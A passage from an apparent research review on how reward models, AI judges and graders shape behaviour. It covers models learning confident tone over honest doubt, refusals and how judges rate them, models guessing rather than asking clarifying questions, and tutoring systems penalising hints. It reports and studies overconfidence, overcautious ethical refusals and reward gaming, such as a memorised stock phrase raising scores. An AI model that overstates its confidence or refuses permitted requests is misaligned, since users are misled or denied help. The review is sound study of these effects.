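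The two groups had different tasks. EMBER's judges had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it, so a hedge was irrelevant. The raters behind the preference data had to choose the better text, and a hedge can make a text less useful or suggest that its author is guessing. Having the correct answer cannot be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-4o had it too and still rejected many hedged replies.

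The results are also closer in size than they seem. A trial with 100 answers would have revealed a drop as large as GPT-4o's but could easily have missed a bias of a few points. The preference data do not consist of matched pairs, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. If they were, the raters' dislike of doubt itself is smaller than 9%.

A preference of that size is too weak to explain the reward models' bias. If it means that plain texts win about 54.5% of the time, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the OpenAssistant reward model, trained on these same datasets, scored plain statements 5.9 points above hedged ones, which corresponds to a 99.7% win rate. That figure exaggerates the bias, because the test replies were only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. When Fein and colleagues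 gave the same model complete but wrong answers, it scored the plain version higher between 61% and 73% of the time. This is still well above 54.5%, so the model either amplified the raters' preference or got part of its bias from another source.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* offers some support for the second possibility. The reward models in that study favoured responses with high confidence scores, but preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the models can hardly have learned this directly from raters. They plausibly learned to favour a confident tone and extended that preference to numbers.

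Outsiders can study closed reward models indirectly by comparing language models before and after training on human preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family without this training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while text-davinci-003, which had it, expressed certainty more often. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found a similar shift in open models, whose stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale after training. A reward model biased against doubt could explain these shifts, but other things change at that stage too, and text-davinci-003 is several generations old.

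### What users lose

Leaving out doubt misleads users because they treat a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people played a trivia game with an AI assistant. They saw only the opening of each of the assistant's answers and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the assistant about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt.

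In later versions of the game, players saw the full answer and learned after each round whether it was right. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy throughout, they made the right choice in 97% of rounds. In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and players made the right choice in 76% of those rounds. They reached only 86% in the next 30, although Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers needlessly early on, players scored 66% at first and 98% afterwards. Each group had only 25 people, and the questions were all about capital cities, but the result suggests that misplaced confidence can harm players' choices for longer than misplaced doubt.

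### Rewarding confidence only when it fits

Removing the direction for doubt from a reward model makes the model roughly neutral about hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tried to make the reward depend on whether the confidence was justified, using two methods that don't require known correct answers.

The first method retrains the reward model on preference data with random confidence scores attached. The model learns to score the high-confidence version of a reply above the low-confidence version if raters chose the reply, and below it if they rejected the reply.

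The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output while the language model is training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply with its confidence statement removed, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 1 point above average and states a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8. A reply that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8 if it states 0.9, but gains 0.6 if it states 0.2. A below-average reply that states zero confidence ends up exactly at the average, so a model cannot beat the average by giving bad answers with low confidence.

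On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a Llama-3-8B model had a calibration error of 0.17 after standard training, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward. Its accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. The methods reduced calibration error much less on GSM8K when the model had to answer without working through the problem. It got only 10% to 12% of the answers right, and its calibration error fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the retrained reward model and 0.80 with the adjusted reward. Both methods also use a high reward as a sign that the answer is right, so a convincing wrong answer can still get a bonus for confidence.

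### Refusals

Refusal needs separate treatment because the evaluator has to decide whether the model should have answered at all. Users tend to dislike it when a model refuses on ethical grounds. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that the study found an ethical refusal cut the win rate from 36% to 8%.

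In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals, such as declining because a reply might be harmful, significantly more favourably than users did. There was no such gap for technical refusals, such as declining for lack of real-time data. A developer who replaces human votes with an AI judge may therefore reward ethical refusals more without doing the same for "I don't have that information", which is closer to abstention.

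The gap does not show which side is mistaken. Someone who makes a harmful request will probably vote against even a justified refusal, while a lenient judge may approve of needless refusals. Distinguishing these errors would require comparing people's and judges' scores separately for refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

Comparing votes on different prompts also mixes the effect of a refusal with the effect of the request. Chatbots' replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants it. Kireyev used this randomness to separate the two effects, comparing near-identical risky prompts in the logs of 15 models and checking whether the user sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest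 drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. The comparison would be misleading if some unmeasured feature of the prompts influenced both the refusal and the user's next step.

Users can continue a conversation without being satisfied with it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimated effect of a refusal was an increase in later messages, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Kireyev attributes the estimated increase to users who kept retrying the request.

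*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared flat refusals with partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but omits details that someone could act on. Partial compliance reduced users' negative perceptions by more than half. The six reward models in the study undervalued it, and the nine language models rarely used it on their own.

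## Do evaluators teach AI systems not to ask clarifying questions?

Language models rarely ask clarifying questions, even about requests that they label as ambiguous when told to check. Evaluators probably contribute to this, because a rater who sees only the next reply has little reason to prefer a question to an answer. But the evidence that they contribute is indirect, and weaker than the evidence that reward models give lower scores to expressions of doubt.

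### Models notice ambiguity but answer anyway

"Who played Annie?" has at least three correct answers, because different actresses took the role in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries. Human annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one condition the models answered the questions, and in another they had to judge whether each one was ambiguous. The table gives the results for six of the ten models.

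| Model | Ambiguous questions it labelled ambiguous | Clear questions it labelled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
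| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Every model except GPT-4 labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of them. The paper's title overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B's labels barely distinguished the two kinds. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is most convincing for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose labels separated the two kinds to some extent.

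Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made the models ask clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o's fell to zero. The passages made it easier to find an answer, but they could not show which film the user meant.

These models are older, but later ones behave similarly. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to answer in their first reply unless the prompt told them otherwise. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88.

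Failing to ask does more harm when a model works as an agent on a long task. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks. A database task might involve finding "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a missing detail only if a question targeted it.

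Four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the details, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for missing details. On the software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task and resolved 14% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 and resolved 61%. GPT-5.5, added to the leaderboard later, solved 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the software tasks.

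### What preference training changed

The main evidence that training causes this habit comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The study used written conversations in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative to each of that person's messages, given the same conversation history. GPT-4 then labelled the human and machine messages as follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", clarifying questions, or none of these.

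GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these three acts. It never asked a clarifying question in the support or persuasion conversations, and it asked them 85% less often than the teachers in the teaching conversations. But people rarely asked clarifying questions either (in 0.3% to 3.8% of messages), so the 77.5% figure mostly reflects the other two acts.

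To find the cause, the researchers used the support conversations to compare open models at successive stages of training. The first stage trains a model to imitate example conversations. The second trains it on preference comparisons, using either PPO, which relies on a separate reward model, or DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly.

| Model and stage | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions | Agreement with people on when to clarify |
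|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% | |
| Mistral 7B, imitation | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% | 9.8 |
| Llama 7B, before either stage | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% | 14.5 |
| Llama 7B, imitation | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% | 14.4 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 5.2 |
| Llama 7B, then PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% | 6.5 |

The last column measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Preference training reduced follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter in all three comparisons, but had no consistent effect on how often the models asked for clarification. That rate doubled for Mistral, barely changed for Llama with DPO, and rose slightly with PPO, the only method here with a separate reward model. These changes are also tiny. The support conversations contain at most 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral went from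 about five clarifying questions to about ten.

Preference training did more harm to the timing of the questions. Llama's agreement with people on clarification fell by more than half, and Mistral's also declined across ten saved versions as preference training went on (correlation −0.78). The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its summary suggests. Preference training made these models ask fewer follow-up questions and clarify at less suitable moments, but it did not clearly make them clarify less.

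In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contain a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones. This is a further hint that evaluators discourage clarifying questions, but the count includes every kind of question, even a closing "Would you like more examples?" The rejected replies may also have lost for other reasons.

### Scoring a question after the user replies

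Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters undervalue clarifying questions because they usually rank candidate replies after seeing only the conversation so far. At that point a direct answer is complete, even if it rests on a guess about what the user meant, while a clarifying question has not yet produced an answer. The proposed remedy is to let the conversation continue and score the question by the answer it leads to.

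Suppose five people ask "Who played Annie?" Two mean the 2014 film, two the 1982 film and one the 1999 film. The model can either name the 2014 actress or ask, "Which film do you mean?"

If the raters see only one turn, they compare a name with a clarifying question. The two who meant the 2014 film choose the name because it is correct. The other three see a name that may or may not be right and a question that doesn't give them an answer. If even one of them chooses the name, it wins by three votes to two, and a reward model trained on the majority choice learns to score it above the question.

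If the raters judge after the user's reply, each of them first answers the question and reads the model's next message. The score of a candidate is the share of people who end up with the answer they wanted:

score = (number of people whose final answer is right) / (number of people)

The direct answer satisfies two of the five people, so it scores 0.4. If the model names the right actress for each film after asking which film is meant, the question scores 1.0 and wins. If the request had specified the 2014 film, both candidates would score 1.0, and the direct answer would win because the method breaks ties in its favour to discourage needless questions. The direct answer would also win if the model knew only the 2014 cast, since asking would still satisfy only two of the five people.

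Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated users, one for each answer that annotators had given to a question. The scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the models' answers matched those that different users wanted.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
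| Always asks, trained with a one-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on results after the reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, imitation only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on results after the reply | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring after the reply beat the one-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. However, that reward model only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so its lower scores show that it was worse at picking useful questions. They don't show that it preferred answering directly to asking a question.

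The last two rows are closer to the original problem because these systems could ask or answer. Training on results after the reply made Llama 2 ask on 56% of requests, up from 12%, and its score rose by 3 points. It still chose poorly when to ask, matching the human labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a system that asked equally often but at random.

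### Testing whether evaluators are the cause

None of these experiments compared a reward model's scores for a clarifying question and a direct answer to the same ambiguous request. The claim that reward models teach systems not to ask is therefore an inference from the way raters work, the UltraFeedback counts and the mixed results of preference training. Su and Cardie also attribute the silence they observed to the reward, but they did not test this explanation.

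A direct test would have the reward model score a clarifying question and a direct answer as replies to "Who played Annie?", and then score the same two replies to "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" A low score for the clarifying question would be fair in the second case, where the user has specified the film. If the clarifying question also scored lower than the direct answer in the first case, where the direct answer is a guess, the reward model would be penalising a useful question.

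Imitation could also partly explain why models rarely ask clarifying questions. Mistral was trained to imitate conversations from UltraChat, and the assistant asks a question in only 11.8% of those samples. A model that copies them will seldom ask, even if no evaluator discourages it. Llama's rate of clarification fell from 3.0% to 2.2% during the imitation stage, before any preference training, although these numbers are again small.

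The role of benchmarks is clearer, since binary grading gives no credit for a clarifying question. Trinh and colleagues note that popular coding benchmarks supply complete instructions, so asking can't improve an agent's score. Developers therefore have little reason to train agents to ask for clarification, even if their reward models score questions fairly.

### Why a question should cost something

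Users have to read and answer every question, so an evaluator that never penalised questions would create a different problem. Dutta and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.4 and a simulated user who had one particular meaning in mind, corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. The figures are averages per AmbigQA conversation, except in the last column, which gives the share of conversations with none of the three faults.

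| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Faultless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 32% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 25% |
| Detailed guidance on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39% |

The simple instruction to ask removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversations. The model used some of the extra questions to confirm things it had already inferred correctly. Accuracy also fell from 63% to 60%. The detailed guidance did better overall, but the researchers developed it from 600 conversations on the same three benchmarks they used for testing.

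The balance depends on the task. When GPT-5.4 had to draw charts from tables, the simple instruction raised the share of faultless conversations from 20% to 30%. The model seldom repeated itself on this task, and the meaning of a request was harder to guess.

A basic rule for weighing these costs compares the chance of satisfying the user before and after a question. Let p₀ be that chance if the model answers now, p₁ the chance if it asks first, and c the cost of the question on the same scale. Asking is worthwhile when

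p₁ − p₀ > c

In the Annie example, p₀ is 0.4 and p₁ is 1.0, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for a question is below 0.6. Above 0.6, the evaluator would again favour guessing. If the request names the film, p₁ equals p₀ and any penalty favours answering, but with no penalty a needless question would score as well as an answer. The right penalty also depends on what a wrong guess wastes, which may be a few seconds of reading or hours of an agent's work.

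Some questions waste time because the user can't answer them. A user can usually quote an error message but is unlikely to know the internal state of a cache manager. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied 500 reports of software faults from which they had removed details, and trained a small model to ask relevant questions that users could answer. A coding agent given the answers solved about 37% of the problems whether the questions came from the small model or GPT-5, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

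Asking questions can also put privacy at risk. Shaikh and colleagues warn that a system that asks many questions may lead people seeking emotional support to disclose sensitive information.

### Three reward designs

Three projects from 2026 reward useful questions directly, with different penalties for poor ones. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench and a matching training method. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) proposed CIGAsk. The third is the training reward that accompanies HiL-Bench.

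| Event | AskBench | HiL-Bench | CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question targets missing information | +0.8, or +1.0 if it covers every gap | +0.3 | +0.30 once per conversation, plus credit for how much the reply helps |
| A question misses the gap | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.30 once per conversation, but little or no credit for the reply |
| The model asks about a complete request | Not in the design | Not in the design | −0.30 |
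| The model answers an incomplete request without asking | −2.0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| The final answer is right | +1.0 | No separate reward | Up to +1.0 |

AskBench starts from questions with known answers and removes details. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The shortened version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. An AI judge has a list of the missing details and reveals those that the model asks about. In the last turn, the penalty is 1.0 for a wrong answer and 2.0 for asking another question, so a model can't keep asking indefinitely.

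This training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 33% to 62% on the incomplete questions. When the model gave a final answer, it had first obtained every missing detail in 68% of cases, up from 21% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, reached 57% accuracy without this training but obtained every detail in only 12% of cases. The same judge model supplied the training reward, simulated the user and graded the test, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

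The trained model also began to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of clearly specified tasks, the share it handled without a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. The scores on those tasks are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight tasks, but the drop fits the design of the reward. The reward has no case in which an immediate answer is correct. It deducts 2.0 for answering straight away and 0.8 for a useless question, so a model in doubt scores better by asking.

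HiL-Bench measures needless questions with a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, recall is the share of gaps that it resolves, and

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If it asks 50 questions to do so, only 8% of them are relevant and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. With five questions, four of them relevant, its Ask-F1 is 80%.

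The training reward is similar, but it adds the share of gaps the agent has found by the end of the task to the amounts in the table. The agent that asked 50 questions would receive 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, and the one that asked five would receive 1.9. The penalty for a miss is still low enough to encourage some exploration. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 to the reward, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%.

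Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 120 tasks in each field and tested it on 30 others. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose, although the reward gave no credit for solving tasks. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. But every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so neither the score nor the training shows whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when its instructions were complete.

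CIGAsk is the only design of the three that trains on both incomplete and complete requests. It also measures how much each reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the credit is

0.3 × [log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it)]

The method limits the difference in brackets to between −0.5 and 2.0. In one test question, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure. If the reply "2019" raised the estimated probability of that figure from 0.3 to 0.9, the question would earn 0.3 × log 3, or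 about 0.33, and it would earn nothing if the reply left the probability unchanged.

On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 after imitation training and 0.80 after CIGAsk, on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. The imitation-trained model had never asked a question. Li and colleagues then removed each part of the reward in turn:

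| Version of the reward | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without credit for the reply | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the bonus and charge for asking | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The last row is the most informative about cause. That version rewarded only the final answer and let the model ask questions without penalty, yet the model asked about just 9% of the ambiguous requests. Models may therefore neglect clarifying questions even when the evaluator doesn't penalise them. If a model rarely asks at the start of training, it has few chances to learn from a final-answer reward that asking helps.

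Even the full version asks clarifying questions too often. Only about 16% of the PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of its clarifying questions concern requests that were already clear. It asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, at about 6% and 9%. The results come from a single training run with a cooperative simulated user, and the method needs training data with ambiguous requests already labelled.

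## Do automated graders mark down students who ask for hints or write differently?

Tutoring software has traditionally counted a request for a hint as a wrong answer, so asking lowers the software's estimate of what the student knows. AI graders also mark down some styles of writing. In one test, a model deducted an average of 1.9 points out of ten from informally worded essays, despite an instruction to ignore style. But a grader with a different design hardly reacted to heavy misspelling.

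### How a hint lowers estimated mastery

An intelligent tutoring system sets problems, gives feedback on each step and offers hints on request. Many of these systems also estimate whether the student has learned each skill, and use the estimate to decide when to move on. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994). It treats a skill as either learned or not learned. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, describe its four probabilities:

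- P(L), the chance that the student has already learned the skill
- T, the chance of learning it at each opportunity to use it
- G, the chance of guessing correctly without it
- S, the chance of slipping (making a mistake despite having it)

After an error, the tutor updates P(L) in two steps. It first works out how likely it is that a student who had the skill made the error, and then allows for the chance that the student has just learned it:

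P(L | error) = P(L) × S / [P(L) × S + (1 − P(L)) × (1 − G)]

new P(L) = P(L | error) + (1 − P(L | error)) × T

These equations allow only two outcomes, a correct step or an error, so designers must count a hint request as one or the other. Wang and Heffernan (2011), in *The "Assistance" Model*, report that the standard models use only the student's first response and mark the question wrong if the student asks for a hint.

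Suppose P(L) is 0.5 and the other three values are 0.1, the figures from which Wang and Heffernan began fitting their model. If the student asks for a hint on the first problem, the update is:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.19

The estimate falls from 50% to 19%, whereas a correct answer would have raised it to 91%. The tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe treat a skill as mastered at 95%. With these values, a student who answers correctly from the start reaches mastery in two problems, while one who asks for a hint on the first problem and then answers correctly needs three.

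The rule also makes guessing better than asking for a hint, as binary grading does for AI models. A student without the skill has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, so the expected estimate after a guess is 26%, compared with 19% after a hint request. If the guess is wrong, the student can still take the hint without lowering the estimate further, because only the first response counts.

A low estimate usually leads to more practice rather than a lower mark. In high schools, the tutors also capped the number of problems in each section and moved students on whether or not they had mastered every skill. At one Pittsburgh school, an average of only 18% of students mastered all the skills in a section. A hint would hurt students more if a teacher used the estimates for grading.

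### When a hint is evidence of weaker knowledge

The calculation assumes that students who lack the skill are nine times as likely to ask for a hint as students who have it. If they were only twice as likely, because many capable students use hints to check their method, the estimate should fall to 33% rather than 10% before the allowance for learning.

Wang and Heffernan measured how well hints predict later performance, using data from 200 students aged 12 to 14 on ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. The table shows how often students answered a question correctly, depending on the help and attempts they had needed on the previous one.

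| Hints used on the previous question | One attempt | 2 to 5 attempts | 6 or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| Up to half of those available | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| More than half, but not all | 63% | 61% | 54% |
| All | 39% | 48% | 44% |

Students who used hints generally did worse on the next question, so a hint request carries some information. But the standard rule counts only the top left cell as a correct answer and treats the other eleven cells alike, although success rates in those cells range from 39% to 72%. Using a few hints predicted a much smaller drop than using all of them, since the last hint usually gives away the answer. The data cover only problem sets students went on to master, so the figures may differ for students who struggled more.

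The standard model can also overestimate students. Corbett and colleagues report a study of 25 programming students in which it predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, while the actual averages were 88%, 81% and 81%. The model could still have underestimated students who often asked for hints, because averages can hide such errors.

Corbett and colleagues note that students at neighbouring computers also help each other, which can make knowledge tracing less valid. A student who types the right answer after asking a friend gets full credit, but one who gets the same help from the hint button does not.

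### Partial credit for hints

Ostrow, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Student Modeling Through Partial Credit and Problem Difficulty*, replaced the all-or-nothing score with a scale. A student earned 0.7 for solving a problem after one hint, 0.3 after several hints, and zero after seeing the answer. They applied the scale to 338,297 problem records from ASSISTments.

Students with a score of 0.7 got the next problem right 69% of the time, compared with 81% for those with full credit and 51% for those with none. The groups include students who made several attempts without a hint, so these figures do not isolate the effect of hints. Some values on the credit scale, which drew on teachers' judgement, were poorly chosen. Students who began by asking the tutor to break the problem into steps earned 0.6 but got the next problem right only 37% of the time, the lowest rate of any group,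 though that group had only 940 records.

Partial credit, combined with a measure of problem difficulty, predicted the next answer about as well as standard knowledge tracing. Wang and Heffernan had earlier made knowledge tracing slightly but reliably more accurate by combining it with their table of hints and attempts. A tutoring system can therefore stop treating every hint as a failure without making its predictions worse.

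*Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) uses a simpler rule, halving the credit for a step completed with a hint. If the step raises a solution's quality score from 81 to 87, the recorded score is 84. This is strictly a mark-down, since the same step earns less with a hint. It is reasonable if the score represents what the student can do alone, because the hint supplied part of the step.

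According to Carnegie Learning's *When and why do skills move in a MATHia workspace?*, asking for a hint in MATHia, a current mathematics program, does not by itself change the skill estimate, but taking a "bottom-out" hint, which gives the answer, lowers it. An error followed by a bottom-out hint on the same step lowers the estimate only once. This fits Wang and Heffernan's data, where the sharpest drop came when students had used every hint.

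A hint can also teach the student something. *Frac-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (2026) keeps correctness and hints as separate records, and counts hints and attempts on the previous problem towards a "pedagogical dose":

dose = 1 + w_h × log(1 + hints) + w_a × log(1 + attempts)

The weights w_h and w_a cannot be negative, so a hint can never lower the dose. If w_h were 0.5, two hints would add about 0.55. The model also uses the ratio of past hints to past attempts. This ratio was called a "gaming index" in the original data file, which implies that frequent requests are a way of cheating the tutor. The paper renames it the "prior-assistance ratio" and draws no conclusion about gaming from it.

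### Do students avoid hints because of the penalty?

Students have a motive to avoid hints if they can see the estimate. The tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe display it in a "Skill Meter", with a shaded bar for each skill. In a Pittsburgh classroom, Janet Schofield observed students competing to raise their bars and to be the first to have skills ticked off. Carnegie Learning calls it a "myth" that asking for a hint lowers the skill value, which suggests that some MATHia users expect a penalty even where none exists.

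Students in Ostrow and colleagues' data used few hints. They started 4.2% of problems by asking for a hint and used about 15% of the hints available. But they got 76% of their first attempts right, so they often didn't need help. When their first response counted as wrong, they used 56% of the available hints.

Some students also hold back for reasons unrelated to scoring. Miwa, Terai and colleagues, in *Stoic Behavior in Hint Seeking when Learning using an Intelligent Tutoring System*, describe students who keep help to a minimum or choose to use less as they go. Low hint use is therefore weak evidence that a penalty deters students. A better test would randomly assign students to two versions of the same tutor, only one of which lowers the visible estimate after a hint, and compare how often they ask for hints.

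### The same answer in a different style

Graders can also penalise the way a student writes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal mathematics answer includes the phrase "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

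Two AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to grade the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average compared with the originals.

| Change to the essay | Llama: points lost | Llama: effect size | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
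| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six losses are statistically significant. The effect size (Cohen's d) appears to be the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, so a high value can reflect a consistent deduction as well as a large one. Llama's deduction for informal language averaged 1.9 points with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so nearly every informal essay lost a similar amount.

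The judges graded mathematics and programming much more evenly. Only one of the twelve comparisons in these subjects was significant, a loss of 0.4 points when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. A judge can check whether x = 4 however it is phrased, but an essay has no single correct answer.

The essays are also the hardest answers to restyle without changing their content. Slang can make a claim vaguer or an argument less precise, and the researchers, who wrote the answers and set the reference scores themselves, report no independent check that the essays remained equally good. Some of the deduction may therefore reflect real differences in the argument, although this explains the points lost to grammar errors less convincingly.

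Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt failed to prevent the bias. They ran no comparison without the instructions, however, so the instructions may still have reduced it. The researchers suggest that models learn to associate informal language with poor content because their training text is mostly formal, but they did not test this.

### A grader that tolerated misspelling

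*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test of professional skills such as teamwork. Students read or watch a scenario, such as a quarrel between two project leaders, and write a short response about how to handle it. GPT-5 models first check the response for relevant features, such as a way of resolving the conflict. A regression (a statistical formula fitted to human ratings) then turns those features into a score from 1 to 5.

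The researchers randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters in 545 responses by 318 students. At an error rate of 30%, "results indicate" became "esflts indicape".

| Share of characters altered | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| 10% | 3.21 |
| 20% | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.98 |
| 35% | 2.80 |
| 40% | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.70 |

The grader still responded to what students wrote. When the researchers paired responses with questions about a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average from 3.11 to 3.28, so a memorised phrase could earn a small, undeserved bonus.

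Simpler language also had little effect. GPT-5 mini rewrote the responses at different reading levels, measured by word and sentence length. On a five-point scale, the average score rose fairly steadily from 2.89 for the simplest versions, at about a third-grade level, to 3.22 for the most complex.

### Why the two results differ

The effect sizes make the two studies seem to conflict more than they do. Walsh and Ivan's figures are consistent with dividing the change in score by the spread of the scores, while Jadhav and colleagues appear to have divided by the spread of the losses, which is much smaller. Comparing points as a share of each scale's range is safer. Grammar errors lowered essay scores by 3% to 7% of the range, and misspelling 30% of the characters lowered professional-skills scores by about 3%. These results are fairly close. The essays lost more, 13% to 21%, for informal language,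 which Walsh and Ivan did not test.

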